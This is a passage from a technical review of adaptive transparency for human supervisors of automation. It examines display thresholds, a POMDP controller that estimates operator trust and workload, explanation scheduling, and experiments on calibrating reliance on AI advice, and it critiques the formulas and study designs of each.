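| 10 | 68 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| 15 | 72 | Hidden | Shown | Shown |
| 20 | 69 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| 25 | 78 | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
| 30 | 74 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| 35 | 66 | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
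| 40 | 58 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| 45 | 55 | Shown | Shown | Shown |

With one threshold, the display changes six times in 45 seconds, mostly because of differences of a few points that could be noise. Each change may draw the operator's eye, and an explanation that disappears after five seconds is hard to read. Either of the other rules reduces the changes to two, but with the delay, the display responds five seconds later to the jump to 78 and would not respond at all to a shorter burst.

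The display can also cause flickering, even without noise. Suppose reading the reasoning adds 12 points to an operator's load. At 76 the system hides the reasoning, and the load falls to 64. If the system restores the reasoning once the load is below 65, the load returns to 76 and the cycle starts again. The gap between the thresholds for hiding and restoring therefore has to be larger than the display's effect on load. With thresholds of 75 and 60, the reasoning would stay hidden until something else reduced the load.

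*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) combines both remedies in a design for an assistant that takes over minor tasks. The design rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state from 1 to 3, both now and in the near future, and takes a weighted average of the current and future ratings for each. If traffic is light now (1) but forecast to be heavy (3), equal weights give a score of 2. The highest of the three scores determines how active the assistant should be. The design uses separate thresholds for raising and lowering the assistant's level of activity, and it typically waits at least as long before lowering the level as before raising it.

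If the estimate of the controller's mental state is too uncertain, the rule ignores it and blocks the assistant's most active mode. This is a sensible precaution, but the published rule also switches the assistant from its middle mode to manual when the estimate becomes unavailable, and heavy traffic can then switch it back. A sensor that kept dropping out could therefore cause the repeated switching that the delays are meant to prevent.

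### Hiding too much and showing too much

A system can wrongly hide information from an operator who has time to use it, or wrongly add information for one who is already overloaded. Because operators usually aren't overloaded, even a fairly accurate classifier may make the first error much more often. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 10 minutes out of 100, and the system classifies 70 per cent of both overloaded and ordinary minutes correctly, close to the *Synheart Capacity* result for new people. The system would hide its reasoning in 7 of the 10 overloaded minutes, but also in 27 of the other 90. The operator could therefore have used the reasoning in 27 of the 34 minutes when it was hidden, or about four-fifths of that time.

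A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more real overload. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the information does for the operator. The bar graphs in the vehicle task save operators some arithmetic, so hiding them by mistake is probably worse than leaving them up during real overload. The graphs may also stay hidden longer because operators who have to do the arithmetic themselves become busier, which keeps their estimated load above the level at which the graphs return.

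The Army's workload panel did none of the aviators' work for them, so wrongly hiding it for a minute would do little harm, while adding it during an emergency could draw attention away from flying. A designer could therefore set a low threshold for hiding the panel and a much higher one for hiding projected arrival times.

Total load is also only a rough guide to whether an operator can take in more information. An operator listening to two radio calls may have a high score but still be able to glance at a graph, while one searching a crowded map may have a lower score but be unable to attend to another visual display. IMPRINT rates visual and auditory demands separately, but a rule that uses only the total ignores the difference.

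## How does a controller choose how much to show?

A controller can predict the likely outcomes of each possible display, assign each outcome a value and choose the display with the highest expected value. This method accounts for what the operator would do with the system's reasoning and how serious a mistake would be, unlike a rule that hides the reasoning whenever the operator's estimated load passes a threshold. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* describes such a controller, which engineers at Purdue University built and tested in 2020, in enough detail to follow the whole calculation.

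### Light or heavy armour

In the Purdue simulation, a person searches 15 buildings as quickly as possible and chooses light or heavy armour before entering each one. A search in heavy armour takes 7 seconds and is always safe. A search in light armour takes 3 seconds, but if there are gunmen inside, the person is injured and loses another 20 seconds recovering.

A robot surveyed each building first and recommended one kind of armour. Half the buildings contained gunmen. The robot was right 70 per cent of the time, and its errors were as likely to be false alarms as misses. Participants did not know how often it was wrong.

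The robot's report came in three versions:

- **Low transparency** gave the verdict (gunmen present or absent) and the recommended armour.
- **Medium transparency** added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had registered. The reading was always on the side of the threshold that matched the verdict.
- **High transparency** also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The images let people look for gunmen themselves, so they are closer to the readings in the spacecraft simulation than to the Recommender's bar graphs.

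### What the images are worth

The average penalties below are not in the article, but they follow from its penalty for each outcome and the robot's accuracy. When the robot recommends light armour, for example, 7 buildings in 10 are empty, so the average penalty for obeying is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9.0 seconds.

| What the person does | Average cost after "light armour" | Average cost after "heavy armour" |
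|---|---|---|
| Obeys the robot | 9.0 s | 7.0 s |
| Does the opposite | 7.0 s | 17.0 s |
| Reads the images perfectly | 4.2 s | 5.8 s |

Light armour is worth wearing only if the building is more than 80 per cent likely to be empty, and when this robot recommends light armour, that likelihood is only 70 per cent. Someone who sees only the recommendation should therefore wear heavy armour in every building, so the recommendation alone doesn't help. The images could make the robot useful. After a "light armour" recommendation, reading them perfectly saves 4.8 seconds compared with following the recommendation and 2.8 seconds compared with always wearing heavy armour. After a "heavy armour" recommendation, it saves only 1.2 seconds.

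Looking at images also takes time. The researchers' model has two workload states, with average response times of about 0.7 and 3.0 seconds. If the images always moved a person from the faster state to the slower one, they would add about 2.3 seconds per building, which is less than they save after "light armour" but more than they save after "heavy armour".

This rough calculation gives the following totals for a mission with equal numbers of the two recommendations, excluding the 0.7 seconds per building that every option takes.

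| Display and behaviour | Search time plus extra thinking time, 15 buildings |
|---|---|
| Verdict only, always obeyed | 120 s |
| Images every time, read perfectly | 109 s |
| Verdict only, heavy armour every time | 105 s |
| Images only after "light armour", read perfectly | 101 s |

Real people misread images, and some need longer than 3 seconds, so the actual gain would probably be smaller. But the last row shows how a changing display could beat every fixed one. Such a display also needs no estimate of the operator's trust or workload, because the robot's recommendation determines what to show.

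### Trust and workload as hidden states

The Purdue controller does estimate them, using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when the relevant state can only be inferred. The model has three main parts.

- The state *s* is a pair: trust (low or high) and workload (low or high). The controller never sees it.
- The action *a* = (*v*, *e*, *τ*) combines the robot's verdict *v*, the person's last experience *e* (whether the previous recommendation was right) and the transparency *τ* (low, medium or high). The controller can set only *τ*.
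- The observation *o* is also a pair: whether the person complied with the recommendation, and how long the response took.

Two sets of probabilities connect the states, actions and observations. The transition probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that a person in state *s* moves to state *s′* after action *a*. The emission probability *P*(*o* | *s′*) is the chance that the controller observes behavior *o* from a person in state *s′*.

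To keep the model small, the researchers assumed that trust affects only compliance, that workload affects only response time, and that neither affects the other. Two verdicts, two kinds of experience and three displays give 12 possible actions. The trust and workload parts of the model therefore each need 24 transition probabilities, one for each combination of action and starting state.

The researchers estimated these from 221 people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each completed one mission with each display. They excluded 25 people who took longer than about 40 seconds to respond at least once, which left 196 people and 8,820 decisions. For trust, they used an extended version of the Baum–Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and re-estimating the probabilities. For workload, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines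 and alters the best of many trial solutions.

In the fitted model, people with low trust reject the recommendation 99.71 per cent of the time, and people with high trust accept it 97.87 per cent of the time. "Trust" therefore means little more than accepting the current recommendation. A person who thinks the robot is usually right, but wears heavy armour because an injury would be so serious, counts as having low trust.

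The workload part of the model gives each state its own ex-Gaussian distribution of response times, which combines a bell curve with an exponential curve and has a long tail of slow responses. A response faster than about 1.19 seconds is more likely to come from the low-workload state.

In three of the four combinations of verdict and last experience, the images were more likely than any other display to turn high trust into low trust. The researchers see this as a benefit, since people who can check the advice can refuse it when it is wrong. After "heavy armour", the probability of moving to high trust or staying there was above 91 per cent. The researchers call this over-trust, but it is the right response when people see only the verdict, because they lose 17.0 seconds on average by disobeying and 7.0 by obeying.

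The images were most likely to keep people in the high-workload state, but medium transparency was better than low at getting them out of it. The researchers suggest that a verdict alone may leave people unsure what to do, so they take longer to decide.

### Estimating the state after each building

The controller's belief *b*(*s*) is the probability it currently gives to each state. After each decision, it updates the belief using

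*b′*(*s′*) = *P*(*o* | *s′*) Σₛ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / *N*

where *b′* is the new belief and *N* is the sum of the numerator over all possible values of *s′*, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. The sum over *s* predicts where the person is likely to be after seeing the display. Multiplying by the emission probability then corrects that prediction using what the person did.

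Suppose the controller predicts an 87 per cent chance that a person has high trust, and the person then rejects the recommendation. A person with high trust rejects it with probability 0.0213, and a person with low trust with probability 0.9971. Multiplying the predicted chance of each trust level by its probability of rejection gives 0.87 × 0.0213 = 0.019 for high trust and 0.13 × 0.9971 = 0.130 for low trust, so the chance of high trust falls to about 12 per cent after a single rejection.

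Response times change the workload estimate less abruptly. If high and low workload are equally likely at the start, the fitted curves imply an 83 per cent chance of high workload after a 2-second response and 97 per cent after a 3-second one. The model can't distinguish overload from careful study of the seven images, and the article reports no workload questionnaire to compare with the model's estimates.

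### Putting a value on each display

The controller also needs a reward, a number for how good each outcome is. The trust part, *R*ₜ, is minus the expected search and recovery time, given the verdict and how likely the person is to accept it. The workload part, *R*w, is minus the average response time in the person's next workload state. The total is

*R* = *ζ* *R*ₜ + (1 − *ζ*) *R*w

where the weight *ζ* sets how much good decisions matter compared with fast ones. At 0.50, a second of searching or recovery counts the same as a second of thinking. At 0.91 it counts about ten times as much, and at 0.95 nineteen times as much.

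A display can also affect later buildings by changing the person's state. The researchers therefore add future rewards, multiplying by a discount factor *γ* = 15/16 for each further building, so that the fifteenth counts for a little over a third as much as the first. They calculate

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σₛ′ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γ* *V*(*s′*)]

*V*(*s*) = max over *τ* of Σᵥ,ₑ *p*(*v*, *e*) *Q*(*s*, (*v*, *e*, *τ*))

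Here *Q* is the total expected reward from taking action *a* in state *s*, and *V* is the most the controller can expect from a state before it knows what the robot will recommend next. *p*(*v*, *e*) is the probability of each combination of verdict and last experience. The two equations depend on each other, so the researchers start with a guess and repeat the calculation until the numbers stop changing. Once the robot has made its recommendation, the controller shows the display with the highest average *Q*, weighted by its belief:

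*τ\** = the *τ* that maximises Σₛ *b*(*s*) *Q*(*s*, (*v*, *e*, *τ*))

This shortcut, called Q-MDP, assumes that the controller will know the person's state exactly from the next step onwards, which makes the calculation much easier than solving the full problem. But this also means the controller never chooses a display to learn more about the person.

With *ζ* = 0.50, the controller never shows the thermal images. After "light armour", it uses medium transparency when high trust and high workload are both likely, and does so more readily if the previous recommendation was right. After "heavy armour", it acts to keep trust high, and gives the bare verdict mainly when trust is probably high, workload is probably low and the previous recommendation was right. So it often responds to high workload by showing more, unlike a rule that hides information from busy operators. With *ζ* = 0.91 or 0.95,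 it shows the images when trust is almost certainly high.

### Counting agreement but not discernment

The rough calculation above suggests that the images are worth showing after "light armour" even when all seconds count equally. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* attributes their absence at that weight to the extra response time. People's imperfect reading probably contributes too. Another likely reason is a feature of the reward formula that the article does not list among its limitations.

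The formula calculates the expected cost by multiplying the probability that the person agrees by the probability that the robot is right, which treats the two as independent. But the images are meant to help people agree when the robot is right and refuse when it is wrong.

After "light armour", a perfect reader agrees in 7 buildings out of 10, always the right 7, and the true average loss is 4.2 seconds. The formula uses only the 70 per cent agreement rate, so it gives 0.7 × 9.0 + 0.3 × 7.0 = 8.4 seconds. After "heavy armour", it gives 0.7 × 7.0 + 0.3 × 17.0 = 10.0 seconds instead of 5.8, which makes a perfect reader look worse than someone who obeys without looking.

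In the terms used for scoring advice, the controller models bias but not sensitivity. It can therefore represent the images making people more cautious after "light armour", but not helping them find the gunmen. A better model would estimate, for each display, how often people agree with right recommendations and how often they agree with wrong ones. The researchers could have estimated this from the same data, since they knew which recommendations were wrong.

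### Why the controller doesn't try to raise trust

The 2020 controller gets no reward for trust itself. The two-part paper *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback* (2019) describes an earlier version and shows why. It used a similar task with harsher penalties. Searching took 15 seconds with protective gear and 5 without, and an injury added two minutes. The robot was right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the model to data from 79 people.

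In the second part, Akash, Reid and Jain (2019) compared two aims for the controller. One rewarded only high trust and low workload, while the other also penalised wrong decisions. Under the first aim, the controller tended to show more information to raise trust when the robot reported no danger and the person probably distrusted it. But obeying a "no danger" report takes 29 seconds on average (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 125), while wearing the gear anyway takes 15. A controller that got people to trust the bare report would therefore nearly double their average time. After testing both aims, Akash and colleagues concluded that increasing trust is not always beneficial and that designers should optimise performance on the task itself.

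In the 2019 model, high transparency was always likely to increase workload. The 2020 study, which used a redesigned interface and a different model, found exceptions, so the fitted probabilities may not carry over even between two versions of the same task.

### What happened when people used it

For the 2020 article, the researchers tested the controller in two more online studies. In the first, 100 people (after exclusions) completed one mission with fixed high transparency, one with the controller at *ζ* = 0.50 and one with the controller at *ζ* = 0.95. In the second, 97 people completed one mission with fixed medium transparency, one with fixed high transparency and one with the controller at *ζ* = 0.91. The order of the missions varied. The analysis also included the 196 people from the original study, who provided the only data on fixed low transparency.

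Among the fixed displays, high transparency led to the best decisions, followed by medium and then low, but people responded faster with low and medium. All three adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both decision quality and speed. The higher the weight on decisions, the closer the results were to those of fixed high transparency. At *ζ* = 0.91, people made better decisions than with fixed medium transparency, but took longer.

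The controller therefore let designers choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but it did not beat the best fixed display on both measures. Overall tests found clear differences among the displays on each measure (χ² of about 230 for both), but such tests don't show whether a particular adaptive policy was better than a particular fixed display.

The experiment also does not show that estimating trust and workload helped, because the researchers compared the controller only with displays that never changed. Switching between sparse and full displays at random would probably give results between the two as well. A simple rule, such as showing the images only after "light armour", might do better than that. Either would have been a useful comparison, because the controller's extra complexity is justified only if matching the display to the person works better than these simpler methods.

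The researchers acknowledge two problems that might have limited the controller's performance. Trust and workload may influence each other, but the model does not allow for this. The transition probabilities also came only from missions with unchanging displays, whereas the controller sometimes changed the display rapidly from one building to the next. Adjusting to each change may take effort, which the model does not include. The researchers suggest retraining the model on data from changing displays. Akash's doctoral dissertation, *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, also analyses how trust and workload affect each other.

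The setting also made the controller's task easier, because the controller received a clear yes or no and a response time for every building. If the supervisor seldom acted, the controller's belief would depend mostly on the transition probabilities.

Other researchers have applied similar models to related problems. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) mentions a trust and workload POMDP for cars that steer and control their own speed under a driver's supervision. *When To Seek Help* (2024) uses one to decide when a robot should ask a person for help, and compares it in experiments with a policy that ignores trust. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), an exploring robot learned when to request help. Its supervisors reported lower workload than with the alternatives tested, and about the same level of trust. Deciding when to interrupt a supervisor, as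 these last two systems do, is related to deciding how much reasoning to show, but neither paper tests the latter.

### Scheduling an explanation by attention

A controller can also keep the content fixed and choose when to present it. Bairy and Fränzle (2024), in *Efficiently Explained*, consider a self-driving car that is about to turn left and stops at a green light to let an emergency vehicle pass. If the car explains too early, the passengers may disregard the explanation because they don't yet know a turn is coming. If it explains too late, they will already be looking around for the reason.

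The scheduler is a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that it treats the current state as known. Each second, the car either explains or waits, and a passenger who has had no explanation may start searching for one. The probability of searching comes from the SEEV model of attention. Because the scene has only one place to look and lasts a few seconds, Bairy and Fränzle treat salience and effort as constant, which leaves

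*P*(attention) = expectancy × value + constant

Expectancy grows steadily with each second that passes. Each possible event adds a cost in workload.

| Event | Workload cost |
|---|---|
| A second of waiting in which the passenger searches for a reason | 0.4 |
| A second of waiting in which the passenger does not search | 0.2 |
| Giving the explanation | 0.3 |
| Each second after the explanation | 0.1 |
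| No explanation needed | 0 |

The program starts at the event and works backwards, comparing the penalty for explaining now with the expected penalty for waiting another second. For events between 5 and 15 seconds away, it recommends explaining 3 seconds beforehand. For events 16 or more seconds away, it recommends an additional explanation near the start.

The car should wait only because the explanation may turn out to be unnecessary, for instance if the passengers work out the reason themselves. Otherwise, with plenty of time left, explaining at once would have the lower total cost, since a second of waiting costs at least 0.2 and a second after the explanation costs 0.1. The three-second answer therefore depends on how likely the explanation is to become unnecessary, and Bairy and Fränzle don't report the probability they used. They call the costs "educated guesses" and tested no passengers.

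*Optimal Explanation Generation Using Attention Distribution Model* (2023), an earlier version of this work, can give the explanation in two parts. For example, the car may detect a hazard ahead before it can tell whether it is a cyclist or a deer. If the event is less than 10 seconds away, the scheduler waits until it has the full explanation. If the event is 10 or more seconds away, it gives the partial explanation after 2 seconds and the rest 3 seconds before the event. This version also used guessed costs and had no participants.

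*Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025), a later study related to the schedule, asked 17 people to play a computer game in a university shop. A colour word appeared on the screen, and players steered a character to collect coins of that colour. They took an average of 2.58 seconds to react, which Bairy and colleagues say validates the three-second window.

The agreement between the scheduler and the game is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scheduler's three seconds came from assumed workload values, while the game measured how quickly people acted on a single word. Nobody compared an explanation given 3 seconds before an event with one given at another time, so the schedule is untested. If the average person needs 2.58 seconds to act on the word "red", many people would probably need more than 3 for a sentence about an emergency vehicle. *Optimising Timing of Explanations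 in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bairy, 2025) extends the approach to explanations with several steps and to several passengers at once.

The scheduler also has a different goal from the Purdue controller. It minimises passengers' workload and does not penalise unnoticed errors. That may suit a passenger who only wants to know why the car has stopped. But searching for the reason is part of a supervisor's job, so a schedule for supervisors would need to account for the value of what they might find.

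### A threshold for withholding information

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026), a theoretical paper, makes the broadest case for withholding information. Margondai and Mouloua argue that explanations make people question their own judgement, which uses up mental capacity and weakens their sense of control. If that sense weakens enough, the theory predicts, people stop using the system's help.

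Their model calls this sense of control autonomy, *A*, and sets it to 1 at the start. It changes over time according to

d*A* = *μ*(*I*) *A* d*t* + *σ* *A* d*W*

where *I* is the amount of information on a scale from 0 to 5, *μ*(*I*) is the resulting tendency of autonomy to rise or fall, d*t* is a small step in time, and d*W* is random fluctuation whose size is set by *σ*. With the values they chose,

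*μ*(*I*) = 0.10 − 0.05*I* − 0.01*I*²

This is positive at low levels of information, zero at *I* ≈ 1.53 and negative above that. At *I* = 4 it is −0.26. A person with average working memory gives up when autonomy drops to 0.5, which takes about 25 minutes on average at that level.

The controller's reward combines the quality of decisions with penalties for changing autonomy and for supplying information. The best policy uses a threshold, providing information at the maximum rate while the benefit of a little more exceeds the penalty, and providing none otherwise. Margondai and Mouloua say that people with more autonomy can tolerate more information, so the system should inform people freely when they have more autonomy and hold back when they are depleted.

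The paper's published formula implies the opposite. Halfway through a session, the threshold is roughly 3.2 − 1.5*A*, so a person with full autonomy (*A* = 1) would stop receiving information at 1.7, while a depleted person (*A* = 0.6) would keep receiving it up to 2.3. But the paper assumes that autonomy makes information more valuable and that each extra piece is worth less than the one before, which together imply a threshold that rises with autonomy. The minus sign is therefore probably a mistake, but an engineer who copied the formula would build a system that overloads depleted people, whom it is meant to protect.

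The paper reports a best information level of 2.0, but with the stated values, the formula for decision quality peaks at about 3.5. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the reported level also needs checking.

In simulations, the adaptive policy produced an average decision quality of 7.8, compared with 6.4 for maximum information and 4.1 for none. Even so, 47 per cent of the simulated users gave up under the adaptive policy, compared with 96 per cent under maximum information and 10 per cent under none. The paper reports that simulations confirmed all five of the theory's predictions, but this shows only that the simulated users followed the equations that generated them. Harm from too much information was one of the assumptions, so its appearance in the results is not evidence that it happens to people.

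Margondai and Mouloua have not yet reported a test on people, though they say a study of four of the predictions is under way. It varies the complexity of explanations and measures participants' working memory and how their sense of control changes over time. They suggest that participants could rate their sense of control on a slider every 30 seconds. That is feasible in a laboratory, but in a control room it would give a busy operator one more thing to do.

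## Do displays that adjust themselves help?

A display that adjusts itself is worth building only if it works better than the best fixed display. The Purdue controller did not clearly do so, since its results fell between those of the sparse and full fixed displays. Other researchers have tried simpler triggers, often with people recruited online, and several compared the adaptive version with something weaker than the best fixed display.

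### More to read for people who fall behind

Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, gave 60 people eight minutes to rescue victims in a simulated disaster area with a robot's help. Each critically injured victim was worth six points, and each mildly injured victim was worth three. Whenever the robot found a victim or an obstacle, it suggested what to do. It could also give its confidence in the suggestion, the factors that most influenced it, and what would have changed it. Each participant worked with one of four versions of the robot.

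| What the robot tracked | When it gave more reasoning | Reliable differences from the random version |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from suggestions followed and rejected | When estimated trust fell | Higher trust |
| Performance, from the gap between predicted and actual score | When performance fell | Higher satisfaction with the explanations (4.23 against 3.74), lower score (19.2 against 25.0) |
| Workload, from estimated mental and emotional load | When estimated workload fell | Higher trust (3.77 against 3.43) |
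| Nothing | At random, for each decision | – |

The version that tracked performance had the opposite of its intended effect. People who fell behind received more to read, and Verhagen and colleagues think the reading probably took up time they needed. If so, the rule made the problem worse, because falling further behind brought up still more text. The version that tracked workload gave busy people less to read but did not reliably reduce their workload or raise their scores.

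With about 15 people per version, the experiment could have missed fairly large effects. It also tested three adaptive versions on five measures, for a total of 15 tests. Fewer than one would be expected to come out significant by chance, and four were significant, but none would remain so after a strict correction for the number of tests.

The random version is a useful control because everyone saw explanations that changed, so change alone can't explain the higher trust. But the researchers do not report how much reasoning each group received, and the group that trusted the robot more may simply have seen more reasoning. They also did not measure whether people were right to trust the robot. Verhagen's 2026 dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, still lists adaptive agents under future work.

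### Warning people who rely on a drone too much

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested warnings that appeared only when people seemed to trust a drone too much. Participants flew a simulated drone along a route and chose at each checkpoint whether to let it look for potholes or inspect the photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, while people still correctly judged 80 to 90 per cent of the images they inspected. A gauge in the corner of the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

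The software counted a choice as over-trust if the participant used the drone when a person would probably do better. It gave a warning if the participant had also done this at either of the previous two checkpoints. The warning appeared after the participant clicked, so it was mainly useful for later choices.

One group received no warnings, and each of the other groups received a different kind. The analysis covers 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 steered the drone away from the checkpoints and ran out of time. The table shows results from the storm. Here *d′* measures how well the person and the drone together distinguished damaged road from sound road, not how well the person distinguished good advice from bad.

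| Warning | People | Inspected by hand | *d′* | Correct inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 18 | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Sentence beside the button | 29 | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

Without a warning, people kept relying on the drone despite the gauge and the thunder. All four groups with warnings inspected more by hand once the storm began. But only the group warned with the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea" inspected reliably more by hand than the group without a warning. It was also the only group with a reliably higher *d′*. The differences in the share of correct inspections could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18).

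The same rule triggered all four warnings, so their wording or form must explain much of the difference between them. The control group had a permanent reliability gauge in the corner, but that is a poor comparison for a sentence beside the button that casts doubt on the choice. No group saw that sentence throughout the storm or at random moments. A permanent notice advising people to inspect by hand in bad weather might have worked just as well.

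The sentence may also have worked as an instruction. During the storm, inspecting by hand was the better choice at every checkpoint, so people didn't need to understand the drone's limits to benefit from the warning. Their results are about what one would expect if they had only switched to manual inspection more often. If people are right 88 per cent of the time and the drone 50 per cent, inspecting 22 per cent of checkpoints by hand gives 58 per cent correct, and inspecting 63 per cent gives 74. The experiment shows that a timely warning can usefully change a habit, but it can't show that people became better judges of when to rely on the drone.

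The method also requires the system to determine whether the person or the drone would do better. Okamura and Yamada controlled the weather in their experiment, so they could assume the answer. The method could in principle also detect people who trust the drone too little, but the experiment tested only over-trust.

### Arguing against the advice

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tried to correct both too much and too little trust. Members of the public answered school science questions, with 30 people in each condition, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, with 20 in each condition. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI system's answer and confidence, and then answered again. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

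Doctors' trust ratings predicted whether they then accepted the system's diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, against 8 per cent when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, against 40 per cent otherwise. These figures cover only cases where the doctor's first answer differed from the system's.

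In the adaptive condition, participants saw an explanation supporting the next piece of advice after a low rating, and a counter-explanation, which gives reasons why the advice may be wrong, after a high one. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and improved accuracy by up to 20 per cent. The experiment therefore changed whether the explanation supported or opposed the advice, as well as when it appeared. Counter-explanations give reasons against good and bad advice alike, so they may help trusting people mainly by making them agree less, which would change their bias rather than their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good advice from bad.

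In a further experiment, the system inserted a forced pause instead. The pause reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, even though it gave people nothing new to read. Some of the benefit of a counter-explanation may therefore come from interrupting a quick decision. A supervisor watching several vehicles may not have time for the interruption.

The trigger is the hardest part to reproduce in a control room. Participants rated their trust after every problem, just after learning who had been right, but supervisors often won't know for hours whether a recommendation was good. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from the interactions themselves, but neither simple rules nor trained models predicted very high or very low trust well enough. This is a problem for designs like the drone warning and the trust-tracking robot, which infer trust from whether people follow advice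 or use the automation.

People also differ in how readily they trust machines in general, which is the subject of *The Role of Dispositional Trust in Adaptive Automation for Trust Calibration* (2025). A designer could measure that trait once, before work starts, but Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies in which it did not predict reliance. They also discuss a method by Bhatt and colleagues that learns which kind of help to offer from each person's past decisions, without estimating trust. They object that the method assumes people will keep responding to each kind of help in the same way, whereas every success or failure changes how much they trust the machine.

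### Was it the timing or the amount?

Suppose an adaptive display hides the Recommender's graphs whenever an operator is overloaded, and operators using it do better than those with the sparse display. They may have done better because the graphs disappeared at the right moments, or only because they saw the graphs most of the time. A yoked control separates these explanations by pairing each operator who has the adaptive display with a second operator, whose screen copies every change on the first's.

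If Ana's graphs disappear on missions 3, 4 and 8 because she is overloaded, Ben's disappear on the same missions, whether or not he is overloaded. Both see the graphs equally often and cope with the same number of changes. If Ana's group still does better, matching the display to the operator's state must have helped.

| Adaptive display compared with | Same amount of information? | Same changes? | What better results would show |
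|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse fixed display | No | No | More information, better timing or both helped |
| Full fixed display | No | No | Hiding some information was better than always showing it |
| Random changes | Only if the experimenter matches it | Roughly, if matched | Choosing the moments helped |
| Yoked display | Yes | Yes | Matching the changes to the operator helped |

The order of the missions matters too. If Ana and Ben fly the same missions in the same order, mission 3 may overload both of them, and Ben's display will then suit him fairly well by accident. If the two groups perform equally well, the system could have adapted to the mission alone. If Ben flies the missions in a different order, his display matches neither his state nor his task, and either mismatch could explain why Ana's group does better. An experiment therefore needs to keep the order the same to justify sensors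 on the operator. It also needs a fixed display that shows everything, because an adaptive display could beat its yoked copy and still be worse than the fixed one.

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, came close to this design in a follow-up to the drone study. People worked through 60 images of distorted text and chose each time whether to type the characters themselves or leave it to an AI system that was right about half the time. On some images they also saw the system's confidence. A model predicted how likely the person was to hand over the image with and without that cue, and the software calculated

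gain = |*r*₀ − *p*| − |*r*₁ − *p*|

where *p* is the system's chance of success, *r*₀ the chance that the person hands over the image without the cue, and *r*₁ the chance with it. The software showed the cue if the gain exceeded a threshold. (The published inequality points the other way, but the paper's description and examples fit this version.) On one image, *p* was 0.854, *r*₀ was 0.349 and *r*₁ was 0.657. The cue would bring the person's willingness to hand over the image closer to the system's real chance of success, with a gain of 0.505 − 0.197 = 0.308, so the software showed it.

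The researchers compared 52 people who received cues chosen in this way with 151 who received them at random, on anything from none to all of the images. People who received fewer random cues were worse at deciding which images to hand over, but having fewer cues made little difference when the model chose them. The interaction was statistically significant (*p* = 0.007) but small, accounting for about 3.5 per cent of the variance left after the other effects.

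This is evidence that the timing of cues can matter separately from their number. A few well-chosen cues may do about as well as a cue on every image, though the evidence doesn't show that they do better. Using fewer cues would still be valuable where each one takes time, as when a robot speaks.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two methods. The group given random cues came from an earlier round of data collection, which was also used to train the model. Second, the random cues were matched to neither the person nor the image, while the model took both into account. Its advantage may have come mostly from picking images on which the system's confidence was informative. A yoked group that saw the same images in the same order would have shown whether predicting each person's behaviour added anything.

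### Fighter pilots and their attention

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, studied pilots doing combat-related tasks during live aerial combat manoeuvres while autonomous software appeared to be flying the aircraft. The pilots had to divide their attention between these tasks and checking on the autopilot. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and how they held their heads, and compared flights with and without a system for calibrating attention. With the system, the pilots performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had lower workload.

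The better performance and lower workload are encouraging, and real flight is a harder test than a browser game. But the experiment only compared having the system with not having it, so it doesn't show what helped. Prompts at regular intervals might also have reminded pilots to look at the right place. An experiment could test whether the timing mattered by giving other pilots the same prompts regardless of where they were looking. The rise in trust is also hard to interpret without knowing how trustworthy the autonomy was.

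*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) discusses adaptive interfaces at length but does not test whether they help, because its display did not adapt. The study put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. The experimenters varied the accuracy of the interface's recommendations and whether participants had a second task, avoiding hostile boats. Participants could open the readings from each aircraft's sensors to check the combined score, so this part of the tablet was closer to on-demand transparency.

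The study is more useful as evidence about what could trigger a display to adjust. Its longer-term aim is a display that changes its transparency when a pilot trusts the aircraft too much or too little, which requires a running measure of trust. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale on the tablet, which blinked if they had not answered for 45 seconds. They also wore a wrist sensor, but the simulator's metal shell caused so much data loss that only the pulse signal was usable, so a display that relied on the sensor would often have lacked the data it needed to adjust.

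### When a blank space could mean two things

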